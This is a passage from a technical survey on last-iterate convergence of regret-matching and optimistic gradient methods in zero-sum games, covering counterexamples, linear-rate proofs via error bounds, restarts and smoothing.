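Payoffs chosen by an adversary can produce even more extreme behaviour. Farina and others constructed payoff sequences on which RM⁺ and PRM⁺ switch back and forth between (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1). For RM⁺ such a sequence is easy to write down. Suppose the totals are (0, a), so the learner plays the second action:

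- If the first action now does better by a, the totals become (a, a) and the learner plays (1/2, 1/2).
- If the second action then does better by 2a, the totals become (0, 2a) and the learner is back at (0, 1).

The payoffs double with each repetition, so in a game with bounded payoffs the pattern must start from tiny values and eventually stop. Nguyen and colleagues found a version for PRM⁺ that never stops. Its payoffs and regret vector shrink by the same factor from one block of rounds to the next, so the strategies keep repeating the same moves.

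On the 3×3 game, the result depends on the prediction and the order of updates. Cai and colleagues started their runs from uniform strategies. Nguyen and colleagues later ran alternating updates on the same game, adding only part of the last regret as a prediction.

| Share of the last regret added | Simultaneous updates | Alternating updates |
|---|---|---|
| None (RM⁺) | gap around 10⁻¹ after 100,000 rounds | gap around 10⁻¹ after 100,000 rounds |
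| 1/10,000 | no run reported | large, oscillating gap up to a billion rounds |
| Half | no run reported | gap down to the limit of numerical precision |
| All (PRM⁺) | gap around 10⁻¹ after 100,000 rounds | 10⁻¹⁰ within about 1,000 rounds |

In Cai and colleagues' failed runs, even the best strategies found were poor, but a finite run cannot prove that the strategies never converge.

Cai and colleagues proved that simultaneous RM⁺ converges on one class of matrix games, those with a strict equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the only best response to the other's. Such an equilibrium is always pure, because a player who mixes two actions at equilibrium must be indifferent between them. Cai and colleagues do not expect this condition to hold in practice, and games like poker, where players have to bluff, do not meet it.

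### One game, two update orders

The 3×3 runs suggest that the order of updates can decide whether the strategies converge at all. Nguyen and colleagues proved this in November 2026 for half-prediction RM⁺, the learner that adds half of the last regret. They used the game

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
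| **Fourth** | −4 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

which is rock-paper-scissors with an extra action that loses to the other three. Nobody should ever play the fourth action, but it moves the players off the equilibrium after a uniform start. Against a uniform opponent, rock earns 1, paper and scissors earn 0.75 each, and the fourth action loses 2.5. Under simultaneous updates, both players therefore move to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0) in round 2, and they never play the fourth action again. From then on the game is ordinary rock-paper-scissors with an uneven start.

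The gap in round 2 is 0.2. Nguyen and colleagues proved that under simultaneous updates, the limit inferior of the gap is at least 1/√3, or about 0.58, so the players end up farther from equilibrium than they were in round 2. Under alternating updates, the same learner with the same start converges to the equilibrium (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0), by their general convergence theorem for this method.

The calculation for RM⁺ near the uniform strategy shows why half a prediction is not quite enough under simultaneous updates. If the learner adds a share λ of the last regret and S is large, the squared distance from equilibrium changes by a factor of about

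1 + 3(1 − 2λ)/S²

per round. Without prediction the strategies spiral outwards, and with λ above 1/2 they spiral inwards. At exactly 1/2 this term vanishes, but a much smaller outward push of about 9/(2S⁴) remains.

With full prediction, the inward pull also depends on the length of the regret vector. Near the equilibrium, simultaneous PRM⁺ is stable only if the total S is above 3. At smaller totals, the steps are so large that the strategies overshoot. If both players start from pure rock, S is only about 2.1 after ten rounds, so the run starts in the unstable range. This fits the cycling Lee and colleagues saw.

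Some learners fail to converge even with alternating updates. In the billion-round run, the gap kept oscillating when alternating updates used a third of the prediction. The matrix game in that run has 177,702 actions per player. Nguyen and colleagues built it, and another with 11,002 actions, by copying the actions of a small 3×3 game many times. On the smaller of the two, using 1/100 of the prediction also left large oscillations, while using half of it brought the gap to the limit of numerical precision on both. Nguyen and colleagues do not know whether alternating learners that use more than half of the prediction, including PRM⁺, can fail in the same way.

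### Methods that keep the whole past

A method can converge on every game and still have no convergence rate that holds for all games. Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024) proved this for a family of methods called optimistic follow-the-regularized-leader in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*. These methods add up all past payoffs, count the latest one twice as a prediction of the next, and choose the strategy that does best against the total minus a penalty for uneven strategies. The best-known member is optimistic multiplicative weights, which makes an action's probability proportional to the exponential of its total times the step size.

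The proof uses a family of 2×2 games, one for each small positive number δ. The row player pays

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1/2 + δ | 1/2 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 1 |

and at the only equilibrium plays row 1 with probability 1/(1 + δ), which is almost 1. The column player plays column 1 with probability slightly below 1/2.

Both players start at 1/2. Column 2 has the higher payoff at first, so the column player moves towards it. Row 1 then has a lower loss than row 2, so the row player moves towards row 1. Once row 1 has a probability above 1/(1 + δ), column 1 becomes the better column, but by at most δ per round. Column 1 therefore needs on the order of 1/δ rounds to make up its early deficit. Meanwhile, row 1's lead over row 2 keeps growing.

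For example, suppose that optimistic multiplicative weights runs with δ = 0.01 and a step size of 0.1, and that column 1 is 20 behind when the probability of row 1 passes 0.99. Column 1 needs at least 2,000 rounds to catch up. By then row 1's lead has grown by more than 400, and the column player can reduce it by at most 0.51 per round. The probability of row 1 therefore stays above 0.99 for nearly 800 more rounds or longer. During this time the probability of column 1 rises past its equilibrium value to roughly 0.7 or higher, where the gap is about 0.2. With δ = 0.001 the delays are about ten times as long, and the gap at the end is no smaller.

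Cai and colleagues proved that, for every small enough δ, the gap still exceeds a fixed positive number in some round later than a constant divided by δ. This holds for every sufficiently small fixed step size and for several standard penalties. The result therefore rules out any last-iterate bound that holds for all matrix games with entries between 0 and 1, depends only on the number of actions and rounds, and goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. They extended the result to larger games by duplicating actions.

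Optimistic gradient descent does have such a bound, of order 1/√T, with a constant that depends only on the number of actions. Like the Euclidean member of the family, it stops at probability 1 when an action keeps doing well. But it projects its stored point back onto the probability distributions in every round, so no further lead builds up. The Euclidean method keeps adding to the total and has to undo the whole lead before its strategy moves again. Cai and colleagues call methods like optimistic gradient descent "forgetful". In their run with δ = 0.01, it converged quickly, while three methods that are not forgetful kept overshooting the equilibrium.

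These results do not rule out a linear rate whose constants depend on the game. Chen-Yu Wei and others proved in 2021 that optimistic multiplicative weights converges linearly on matrix games with a unique equilibrium, which every game in the family has. The lower bound limits how good the constants can be. If the error is at most C·ρ^t and is still above a fixed number after about 1/δ rounds, then for a fixed C, 1 − ρ must shrink at least in proportion to δ. On a game with tiny δ, a run would appear not to converge for a very long time, and its error would then follow a straight line on a semi-log plot.

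The theorem does not cover regret matching, which has no fixed step size. The connection is an analogy based on earlier work, which showed that RM corresponds to follow-the-regularized-leader and RM⁺ to gradient descent. RM keeps negative totals, which have an effect similar to row 1's lead in the 2×2 games, while RM⁺ resets them to zero. Cai and colleagues consider their result consistent with the much better performance of RM⁺ in practice. Resetting does not guarantee convergence, though, since RM⁺ fails to converge on rock-paper-scissors and the 3×3 game.

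Their paper left two questions open. They conjecture that shrinking step sizes would not help, and in a test with adaptive steps the cycles became smaller but took longer. They also had no result on the best iterate, which could be much better than the last one because the strategies pass near the equilibrium as they cycle.

### What an explanation has to account for

These examples show that small regret cannot explain the linear convergence in the benchmarks, because plain regret matching has small regret on rock-paper-scissors and still cycles there. A proof for PRM⁺ also cannot allow arbitrary payoffs, since some payoff sequences keep a learner's strategies moving forever. The proof has to use the fact that the payoffs come from another learner of the same kind, and it has to take the order of updates into account.

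The length of the regret vector may explain part of the benchmark pattern, since IR-PRM⁺ and AdOGD, whose steps cannot grow, did well under every update order. But when Nguyen and colleagues ran alternating PRM⁺ on another 3×3 game, the gap of the averages still fell roughly like 1/T even though both players' regret vectors shrank between rounds 100,000 and 1,000,000. An explanation for alternating PRM⁺, the version that solvers use, therefore has to account for why its shrinking vectors do not destabilise play as they do under simultaneous updates.

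Finally, a theorem must allow the rate to depend on the game. In the benchmarks, half-prediction CFR⁺ solved the pursuit-evasion game quickly but made slow progress on liar's dice with six-sided dice. A theorem that guarantees linear convergence on every game is compatible with both results, but without an estimate of ρ it could not be used to predict whether the fast phase begins after a hundred rounds or a billion.

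## Proofs of linear convergence for gradient methods with a fixed step size

*Linear Last-Iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-Point Optimization* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that optimistic gradient descent ascent (OGDA) with a small fixed step size converges linearly in the last iterate on every matrix game, including games with many equilibria. It does so from any starting point, at a rate that depends on the game. The proof uses the fact that the Nash gap in a matrix game grows at least in proportion to the distance from equilibrium. OGDA has to move as long as the gap is large, and its movement brings it closer to equilibrium.

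### The error bound

Write z for the pair of strategies (x, y), and let F(z) = (−Ay, Aᵀx). Each player improves by moving against their own part of F. For any two pairs z and z′,

F(z)ᵀ(z − z′) = x′ᵀAy − xᵀAy′.

The right-hand side is the sum of the row player's gain from switching alone from x to x′ and the column player's gain from switching alone from y to y′. Its maximum over z′ is therefore the Nash gap.

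Let dist(z) be the Euclidean distance from z to the nearest equilibrium. The condition that Wei and colleagues use, which they call saddle-point metric subregularity, requires constants C > 0 and β ≥ 0 such that for every z that is not an equilibrium,

max over z′ of F(z)ᵀ(z − z′) / ‖z − z′‖ ≥ C · dist(z)^(β+1).

The left-hand side is the largest gain per unit of distance moved. If β = 0, this gain is at least C times the distance from equilibrium. If β = 1, it may be as small as C·10⁻⁶ at a distance of 10⁻³, so the players may have very little incentive to correct a small error.

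A simpler version suffices for matrix games. Anagnostides and Sandholm (2024), in *Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games*, state it as

Gap(z) ≥ κ · dist(z)

for some κ > 0. Two pairs of strategies in a matrix game are never more than 2 apart, so this inequality implies the condition above with β = 0 and C = κ/2.

Every game with a bilinear payoff xᵀAy satisfies the inequality if the strategy sets are polytopes (bounded sets with flat faces, such as a triangle or a cube). Let v be the value of the game. A strategy x for the row player is optimal if (xᵀA)_j ≥ v for every column j. The row player's share of the gap is the largest shortfall, v − min_j (xᵀA)_j. Each shortfall is linear in x, so the graph of this share looks like a valley with flat sides, and the optimal strategies form its floor. Each side rises from the floor at a positive slope, and there are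 finitely many sides, so the smallest slope is also positive.

To prove this, Wei and colleagues take the optimal strategy x* nearest to x and write d = x − x*. Because x* is the nearest point, d is a sum of outward normals, with nonnegative weights, of the constraints that hold with equality at x*. Some of these constraints define the strategy set, such as x₁ ≥ 0, and the others are the optimality conditions. The squared length of d is then a sum of these weights times the inner products of the normals with d:

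- A constraint of the strategy set contributes at most zero, because x satisfies it too.
- An optimality condition contributes its weight times the shortfall of x in that column, which is at most the row player's share of the gap.

The weights are at most a constant W times ‖d‖. With k optimality conditions, this gives ‖d‖² ≤ k·W·‖d‖·(row player's share of the gap), so the row player's share is at least ‖d‖/(kW). The constants depend only on the set of constraints that hold with equality, and there are finitely many such sets. The same argument bounds the column player's share.

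### Matching pennies

In matching pennies the row player wins 1 if the two coins match and loses 1 if they differ. At equilibrium both players show heads half the time. Suppose the row player shows heads with probability 1/2 + a and the column player with probability 1/2 + b. Then Ay = (2b, −2b) and xᵀA = (2a, −2a), so

Gap = 2|a| + 2|b|.

Each deviation changes two probabilities, that of heads and that of tails, so the distance to equilibrium is √(2a² + 2b²) = √2·√(a² + b²). The sum |a| + |b| is never smaller than √(a² + b²), and therefore

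Gap ≥ 2·√(a² + b²) = √2 · dist.

The two sides are equal when only one player deviates, so κ = √2 is the best possible constant. The coin game from the first section, with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1), has the same constant. In that game, a player's share of the gap rises by 3 per unit of probability in one direction and by 2 in the other, and the smaller slope determines κ.

### The optimistic gradient update

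Plain gradient descent ascent does not converge on matching pennies. If each player takes a gradient step with step size η, their deviations (a, b) from equilibrium become (a + 2ηb, b − 2ηa). The squared distance grows by a factor of 1 + 4η² every round, and the players spiral outwards, as they do under RM⁺ on rock-paper-scissors.

OGDA adds a prediction. Besides the pair z_t that the players use in round t, it keeps a stored pair w_t:

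z_t = Π(w_t − ηF(z_{t−1})),

w_{t+1} = Π(w_t − ηF(z_t)).

Here Π maps a point to the nearest pair of valid strategies. The first line uses the last round's payoffs as a guess for this round's, and the second line updates the stored pair with the actual payoffs. Each round needs only one evaluation of F.

The faster the payoffs can change, the smaller the step size must be. F is Lipschitz with constant L if ‖F(z) − F(z′)‖ ≤ L‖z − z′‖ for all z and z′. In a matrix game, L is the largest singular value of A, which is 2 in matching pennies. The theorem assumes η ≤ 1/(8L), though Wei and colleagues note that any η below 1/(2L) is sufficient.

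### Proof of the linear rate

The proof follows a potential, which is the squared distance of the stored pair from equilibrium plus a small correction:

Θ_t = dist(w_t)² + ‖w_t − z_{t−1}‖²/16.

It compares this potential with the squared movement in round t,

M_t = ‖z_t − w_t‖² + ‖w_{t+1} − z_t‖².

**The potential falls by the squared movement.** If u′ = Π(u − g), then every valid pair p satisfies

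2gᵀ(u′ − p) ≤ ‖u − p‖² − ‖u′ − p‖² − ‖u′ − u‖².

Let z* be the equilibrium nearest to w_t. Apply the inequality to the second line of OGDA with p = z*, and to the first line with p = w_{t+1}. Adding the results gives

2ηF(z_t)ᵀ(z_t − z*) ≤ ‖w_t − z*‖² − ‖w_{t+1} − z*‖² − M_t + E_t,

where E_t = 2η(F(z_t) − F(z_{t−1}))ᵀ(z_t − w_{t+1}) is the cost of the prediction error.

The left-hand side equals 2η(x*ᵀAy_t − x_tᵀAy*). It is never negative, because x* guarantees a payoff of at least the value of the game against any opponent, and y* limits any opponent to at most that value.

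The prediction error is small because the payoffs change only as much as the strategies do. The points z_t and w_{t+1} both start from w_t, and their steps differ by η(F(z_t) − F(z_{t−1})). Projection cannot increase this difference, so

E_t ≤ 2η²L²‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖² ≤ ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖²/32 ≤ (‖z_t − w_t‖² + ‖w_t − z_{t−1}‖²)/16.

The correction in the potential absorbs the last term, which leaves

Θ_{t+1} ≤ Θ_t − (15/16)·M_t.

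**The movement is at least proportional to the distance.** Since w_{t+1} is a projection, every valid pair z′ satisfies

ηF(z_t)ᵀ(w_{t+1} − z′) ≤ ‖w_{t+1} − w_t‖ · ‖w_{t+1} − z′‖.

Replacing F(z_t) with F(w_{t+1}) changes the left-hand side by at most ηL‖z_t − w_{t+1}‖·‖w_{t+1} − z′‖, and ηL is at most 1/8. Now divide by ‖w_{t+1} − z′‖, choose the best z′ and apply the error bound with β = 0:

ηC · dist(w_{t+1}) ≤ ‖w_{t+1} − w_t‖ + ‖w_{t+1} − z_t‖/8.

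So OGDA can only stand still at an equilibrium. Squaring both sides gives M_t ≥ (32/81)·η²C²·dist(w_{t+1})².

**Together they give a contraction.** The movement M_t also contains ‖w_{t+1} − z_t‖², which is the other part of the next potential. Hence (15/16)·M_t ≥ c·Θ_{t+1} with c = min(16η²C²/81, 1/2), and

Θ_{t+1} ≤ Θ_t / (1 + c).

The potential shrinks by a constant factor in every round. For the strategies that the players actually use, Wei and colleagues obtain

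dist(z_t)² ≤ 64 · dist(w₁)² · (1 + c)^(−t).

The gap is at most a constant times the distance, so it converges linearly too.

In matching pennies, L = 2 allows η = 1/16, and C = √2/2 then gives c = 1/2592, so the theorem guarantees one more correct digit of the distance about every 12,000 rounds. As long as the strategies stay away from pure heads and pure tails, the projection changes nothing, so one can solve the OGDA recursion exactly. In the long run, the squared distance shrinks by 1.6 per cent per round, which adds a correct digit about every 290 rounds. Plain gradient descent ascent with the same step size moves away from equilibrium at almost the same speed.

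Without the error bound, the argument no longer proves a linear rate, but it still proves a slower one. The potential is never negative, so the squared movements have a finite sum, and so do the squared gaps. The average gap of the first T pairs is therefore at most a constant divided by √T, where the constant does not depend on C.

### Strategy sets with curved edges

If the error bound holds only with β > 0, the same steps give

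Θ_{t+1} ≤ Θ_t − c′·Θ_{t+1}^(β+1)

for some constant c′. With β = 1, the potential falls by roughly c′ per cent when it is 0.01, but by only a hundredth of that when it is 0.0001. Each further digit therefore costs ten times as many rounds as the one before. In general, the potential shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/β), which is a polynomial rate.

This can happen even with a bilinear payoff, if the strategy sets are not polytopes. Wei and colleagues take the payoff x₂y₁ − x₁y₂, which x minimises and y maximises. The x player chooses a point with 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1/2 and x₁² ≤ x₂ ≤ 1/4, and the y player has the same constraints. The only equilibrium has both players at the origin. If x is the point (s, s²) on the parabola x₂ = x₁², the best reply is y = (s/2, s²/4), which gains only s³/4. When s = 0.1, x is about 0.1 from equilibrium but loses at most 0.00025.

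The error bound holds in this game with β = 3. Wei and colleagues proved that OGDA, started with both players at (1/2, 1/4) and with a step size of at most 1/64, is at least 1/(2(t + 1)) away from equilibrium in round t, so it needs at least about 500,000 rounds to come within 10⁻⁶.

### Optimistic multiplicative weights

The same paper proves the theorem on optimistic multiplicative weights mentioned in the previous section. The theorem assumes that the matrix game has a unique equilibrium z*, that the payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and that the step size is at most 1/8. Under these assumptions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from z* to the current pair of strategies z converges linearly to zero. This divergence is the sum of z*_i·ln(z*_i/z_i) over all actions of both players.

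The potential argument works as before, with the divergence in place of the squared distance, but the lower bound on movement is harder to prove. Multiplicative weights changes each probability in proportion to its current size, so a probability of 10⁻⁹ barely moves even if its equilibrium value is 0.3. Small movement therefore no longer implies that the players are close to equilibrium.

Wei and colleagues therefore first show that the probability of an equilibrium action cannot get arbitrarily small. The potential never rises, and with a uniform start it is at most ln(mn), where m and n are the numbers of actions. An action with equilibrium probability p therefore always has probability at least (mn)^(−1/p). Given this lower bound, the divergence falls at least as fast as 1/t. Once the players are close enough to equilibrium, a second argument gives the linear rate. In a game with a unique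 equilibrium, every unused action earns strictly less than the used ones, so its probability shrinks by a constant factor per round.

The floor can be extremely low. In a 10×10 game where some equilibrium action has probability 0.01, it is 100^(−100), or 10⁻²⁰⁰, and the guaranteed rate contains its cube. For the 2×2 game with δ = 0.01 from the previous section, the floor is about 10⁻⁶¹, so this guarantee and the lower bound given there still allow a very wide range of rates.

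In experiments the method did far better than this. Wei and colleagues ran both methods on a random 32×32 game, and all the curves eventually became straight lines on a semi-log plot. Larger step sizes gave steeper lines, although multiplicative weights diverged at step sizes of 11 and above. OGDA was generally faster. Both methods also appeared to converge linearly on a 5×5 game with infinitely many equilibria, so Wei and colleagues conjectured that their uniqueness assumption is stronger than necessary.

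### How small the constant can be

OGDA's rate depends on κ, and Anagnostides and Sandholm show that κ can be arbitrarily close to zero even in a 3×3 game. In their game, each player chooses one of three actions. The row player wins γ if both choose the first action, 2γ if both choose the second, 1 if both choose the third, and nothing otherwise, where γ is tiny. At equilibrium both players use the probabilities (2, 1, 2γ)/(3 + 2γ), so they almost never choose the third action.

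Now suppose the row player always chooses the third action and the column player always chooses the first. The row player could gain γ by switching to the first action, and the column player, whose loss is already zero, could gain nothing. The gap is therefore γ, but the row player's strategy is about as far from equilibrium as possible. With γ = 10⁻⁶, a solver would report an error of one millionth even though the row player gives probability 1 to an action that should have a probability below one millionth.

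For this γ, κ is about 5·10⁻⁷, and the proof guarantees only that the distance falls tenfold about every 2·10¹⁶ rounds. The method itself is also slow. The largest payoff, 1, limits the step size to 1/8, and at this step size the players adjust the balance between the first two actions extremely slowly, because so little payoff depends on it. Near the equilibrium, the squared distance shrinks by a fraction of about 2η²γ² per round, so a tenfold reduction in the distance still takes more than 10¹⁴ rounds.

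Anagnostides and Sandholm then ask how typical such games are. They use smoothed analysis, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced to explain why the simplex algorithm is fast in practice despite its bad worst case. An adversary chooses a payoff matrix with entries between −1 and 1, and independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every entry. With high probability, κ is at least a polynomial in σ and 1/(mn). OGDA and extragradient descent ascent therefore reach a gap of ε in a number of rounds polynomial in m, n and 1/σ, times log(1/ε). In the 3×3 example, noise of size 0.01 would typically raise the stakes from 10⁻⁶ to around 0.01.

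The proof first bounds κ from below by three features of the equilibrium:

- the smallest probability of any action that a player uses,
- the margin by which the unused actions are worse,
- how far the linear equations that determine the mixture are from having no unique solution.

The first two matter for finding out which actions to use, and the third for finding the right probabilities. The proof then only needs to show that the noise rarely makes any of these close to zero. This is hard because the set of used actions depends on the noise, and there are too many possible sets to treat one by one. The bound also applies without noise. If no perturbation of the matrix up to size δ changes the set of used actions or makes the game degenerate, the number of rounds is polynomial in m, n and 1/δ, again times log(1/ε).

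The result has little bearing on any particular benchmark game. The payoffs of a card game, for example, follow from its rules, with many exact ties and no noise. The lower bound on κ also assumes a unique equilibrium, whereas the games that Nguyen and colleagues built by copying actions have many. Anagnostides and Sandholm did not try to optimise the polynomials, did not obtain a polynomial bound for optimistic multiplicative weights, and left sequential games to future work.

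### Earlier linear rates and restarts

Linear rates were proved for other gradient-like methods before OGDA. Paul Tseng proved one for the extragradient method in 1995. In 2012 Andrew Gilpin, Javier Peña and Tuomas Sandholm obtained one by repeatedly restarting Nesterov's smoothing technique. Their method runs the technique until the gap is below a target, divides the target by a fixed factor, and starts again from the current strategies.

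Restarting works because of the error bound. Starting at distance d from equilibrium, the smoothing technique needs a number of rounds proportional to d/ε to reach a gap of ε. If the current gap is g, the error bound implies that the distance is at most g/κ, so reducing the gap to g/2 takes a number of rounds proportional to (g/κ)/(g/2) = 2/κ. This number is the same at every stage, so the gap halves at regular intervals. The number of rounds per digit of accuracy grows like 1/κ, while in the OGDA proof it grows like 1/κ². In the 3×3 example, these factors are 10⁶ and 10¹².

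In 2023, David Applegate and others used the same error bound, which they called "sharpness", to prove linear rates for restarted primal–dual methods. These methods solve linear programs, which include matrix games. Restarts also give linear rates for some versions of regret matching.

### Optimistic methods on game trees

Strategy sets in sequence form are polytopes, so the error bound holds with β = 0 and the OGDA proof applies unchanged. Lee and colleagues state this as a corollary, with a step size of at most 1/(8P), where P is the total number of sequences of both players and a crude upper bound on L. A game with 10,000 sequences would require a step size of at most 1/80,000. Because c contains η², a step size ten times smaller weakens the guarantee a hundredfold.

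Each update requires a projection onto the whole strategy set, which is much more work than a projection at each information set, so Lee and colleagues also studied dilated methods. Every method of this kind balances payoffs against a penalty for moving away from the stored strategy. A dilated penalty applies separately to the distribution at each information set, weighted in proportion to the player's own probability of reaching that set. The update then goes through the tree from the bottom up, much as in CFR. However, the value of an action includes the new strategies further down and the penalty for changing them, while CFR uses the current strategies and no penalty. These changes make the local updates add up to a single step on the whole strategy set.

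| Method | Proved for the last iterate | How it computes an update |
|---|---|---|
| OGDA | linear | projection onto the whole strategy set |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | squared distance at most of order 1/t, if the equilibrium is unique | numerical optimisation over the whole strategy set |
| Dilated OGDA | convergence, without a rate | one projection per information set |
| Dilated optimistic multiplicative weights | linear, if the equilibrium is unique | a formula at each information set |

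Lee and colleagues compared the last iterates of these optimistic methods with the average iterates of CFR⁺ on three games. They tuned the step size of each optimistic method for each game, whereas CFR⁺ has no step size. On Kuhn poker and a pursuit-evasion game, the optimistic methods were much better than CFR⁺, and their curves were nearly straight on a semi-log plot. On Leduc poker, CFR⁺ was best, though the optimistic methods were still converging. The step sizes used on Leduc poker were much larger than the theorems allow, because the permitted ones took too long to show any progress, so the linear guarantee may not apply to those runs.

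*Fast Convergence of Optimistic Gradient Ascent in Network Zero-Sum Extensive Form Games* (Piliouras, Sim and colleagues, 2022) proves a linear rate for networks of players in which each pair of neighbours plays a sequential game and all players' payoffs always sum to zero. Piliouras and colleagues rewrite the network as one symmetric two-player game on a larger polytope, then adapt the proof of Wei and colleagues.

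Chakrabarti, Farina and Kroer (2023), in *Efficient Learning in Polyhedral Games via Best Response Oracles*, approximated each computationally demanding projection with best responses, each of which takes one pass through the tree. The method uses on the order of log t best responses in round t and keeps the linear rate, up to the approximation error. The rate again depends on a constant of the game that is hard to estimate.

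### What the proof assumes

Besides the error bound, the OGDA proof relies on three assumptions. The first is that the step size is fixed in advance. It has to be small enough for the potential to fall despite the prediction errors, but it must not shrink towards zero, because the lower bound on movement is proportional to it. Both players also have to use the same step size, since the potential adds up their squared distances. Regret matching meets neither requirement, because the length of each player's regret vector sets the effective step size.

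The proof also assumes that F is Lipschitz. This bounds the prediction error by a fixed multiple of the movement and lets the proof replace F(z_t) with F(w_{t+1}). Payoffs in a matrix game are Lipschitz in the strategies, but not in the totals that regret matching keeps when these are close to zero.

Finally, F has to be monotone, meaning that (F(z) − F(z′))ᵀ(z − z′) is never negative. In a matrix game or in sequence form it is zero. Monotonicity ensures that F(z_t)ᵀ(z_t − z*) is not negative, which the proof needs for the potential to fall. The payoffs that CFR passes to its separate learners are not monotone. Zhang and colleagues ran AdOGD inside CFR in their benchmark, so the theorems for OGDA do not explain its curves on game trees.

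## Proofs for regret matching with smoothing, restarts or altered payoffs

RM⁺ is itself a projected gradient method, except that it moves the regret totals rather than the strategies. Let r be the pair of regret vectors, one for each player, and let G(r) be minus the regrets of a round in which both players play in proportion to r. Replacing negative entries with zero is the same as moving to the nearest nonnegative vector, so RM⁺ takes the step

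r_{t+1} = Π(r_t − G(r_t)),

where Π is the projection onto the nonnegative vectors. The OGDA proof would carry over to predictive versions of this step if G were Lipschitz and monotone, but it is neither. Several groups have therefore changed the method, or the game it solves, until a proof worked.

### Why the gradient proof fails for regret totals

G is not Lipschitz near zero, where a tiny change in the totals can change the strategies completely. The OGDA proof requires the prediction error to be at most a small multiple of the movement, but near zero the error can be far larger.

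Monotonicity fails for a different reason. In their 2023 paper on regret matching, Cai and colleagues use a zero-sum 2×2 game in which the row player loses 3 in column 1 and 1 in column 2 if it plays row 1, and 4 and 5 if it plays row 2. Row 1 gives the smaller loss in both columns, and column 1 is the best reply to it, so the only equilibrium is row 1 against column 1. Suppose both players play their second action and have a regret total of 1 on it. The row player loses 5 and would have lost 1 in row 1, so its regret for row 1 is 4. The column player gains 5 and would have gained 4 in column 1, so its regret for column 1 is −1.

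The totals (a, 0) for the row player and (b, 0) for the column player represent the equilibrium for any positive a and b. The inner product of the round's regrets with the direction from the current totals to this point is 4a − b. If a = b = 1, it is 3, and the update moves towards the point. If a = 1 and b = 5, it is −1, and the update moves away, although the point represents the same equilibrium.

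In a zero-sum game, the sum of the two players' gains from switching to equilibrium strategies is never negative. But here each player's gain is weighted by that player's own total, and the weighted sum is sure to stay nonnegative only if the weights are equal. So G satisfies only the Minty condition, meaning that there is at least one solution the update never points away from. If G were monotone, this would hold for every solution.

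### Keeping the totals away from zero

The smoothed methods from the benchmarks, extragradient RM⁺ (ExRM⁺) and smooth PRM⁺, which Farina and others introduced in 2023, repair the first defect. They project onto the totals whose entries sum to at least 1 for each player. On this smaller set, G is Lipschitz with the constant

L = √6 · s · d,

where s is the largest singular value of A and d is the larger of the two players' numbers of actions. ExRM⁺ is the extragradient method applied to G with a step size η below 1/L. Smooth PRM⁺ is the OGDA update applied to G with η at most 1/(8L).

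The Minty condition is then enough for convergence. Write r̃_t for the trial point of ExRM⁺ in round t. For every equilibrium z* and every number a ≥ 1, Cai and colleagues obtain

‖r_{t+1} − az*‖² ≤ ‖r_t − az*‖² − (1 − η²L²)·‖r̃_t − r_t‖².

The distance to az* never grows, and the squared lengths of the trial steps have a finite sum, so the trial steps shrink to zero. The gap after each round is at most 12/η times the length of that round's trial step, so it also shrinks to zero. If η = 1/(√2·L), at least one pair of strategies from the first T rounds has a gap of at most 24·L·‖r_0 − z*‖/√T. This bound applies to the best iterate and not necessarily the last, because a larger trial step can follow a small one.

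Even with a vanishing gap, the totals could drift forever among the infinitely many points that represent equilibria, with steps of size 1/t, for example, which shrink to zero but add up to infinity. To exclude this, Cai and colleagues compare any two limit points of a run:

- Both must be equally far from az* for every a ≥ 1, since the distance to az* never grows.
- From this it follows that the row player's two sums of totals add up to the same number as the column player's two.
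- If there were three different limit points, this could hold for every pair only if the two players' sums were equal at each point.
- A limit point with equal sums has the form az* itself. The distance to it never grows, so the whole run converges to it.

A run therefore has at most two limit points, and it cannot keep jumping between them because its steps shrink to zero. The strategies of ExRM⁺ thus converge to a single equilibrium, and a similar proof works for smooth PRM⁺. According to Cai and colleagues, this was the first last-iterate result for any problem of this kind under the Minty condition alone.

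The proof gives no linear rate, even though matrix games satisfy the error bound. The inequality above measures the distance to points where both players have equal sums. In experiments, the totals often converge to a point with unequal sums, so this distance does not go to zero and cannot shrink by a constant factor every round.

### Restarts

Cai and colleagues get a linear rate by restarting the methods from time to time. A restart divides each player's totals by their sum. This leaves the strategies unchanged and makes the totals equal to them, so the error bound applies directly to the distance from the totals to the nearest equilibrium.

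Suppose the algorithm restarts at distance D from equilibrium. At least one of the next T rounds has a gap of at most 24LD/√T, so by the error bound, the strategies of that round are at most 24LD/(κ√T) from equilibrium. For T = (48L/κ)², this is D/2. Restarting from such a round each time would halve the distance every (48L/κ)² rounds.

A solver cannot follow this recipe, because κ and the distance to equilibrium are unknown. It can compute the length of its own trial step, which bounds the gap. The restarted version of ExRM⁺ therefore restarts for the k-th time when the length of the trial step is at most ρ/2^k, where ρ = 4/√(1 − η²L²). At that moment, the distance to equilibrium is at most a constant divided by κ·2^k. The squared lengths of the trial steps that follow add up to at most a multiple of that distance squared, so within N more rounds at least one step has length at most a constant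 divided by κ·2^k·√N. The next threshold is ρ/2^(k+1). The factor 2^k cancels, so the number of rounds until the next restart is at most a constant times 1/κ² at every stage, although the algorithm does not use κ. Between restarts, the gap stays below a fixed multiple of 2^(−k), so the bound covers the last iterate.

The guaranteed rate is very slow. In matching pennies, s = 2 and d = 2 give L ≈ 9.8, and κ = √2. With η = 1/(√2·L), up to about 110,600 rounds can pass between restarts, and the theorem guarantees one more correct digit about every 760,000 rounds, compared with about every 12,000 for the OGDA theorem.

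Both restarted methods did much better than this in practice. Cai and colleagues ran them with η = 0.05 on the 3×3 game and a random 10×15 game. Both converged linearly, and on these two games the restarts made them faster. The semi-log plots include the line 0.998^t for comparison, which gains a digit about every 1,150 rounds. The theorem does not strictly cover the runs, because by the formula for L, ExRM⁺ needs a step size below about 0.023 on the 3×3 game, and smooth PRM⁺ needs one below about 0.003.

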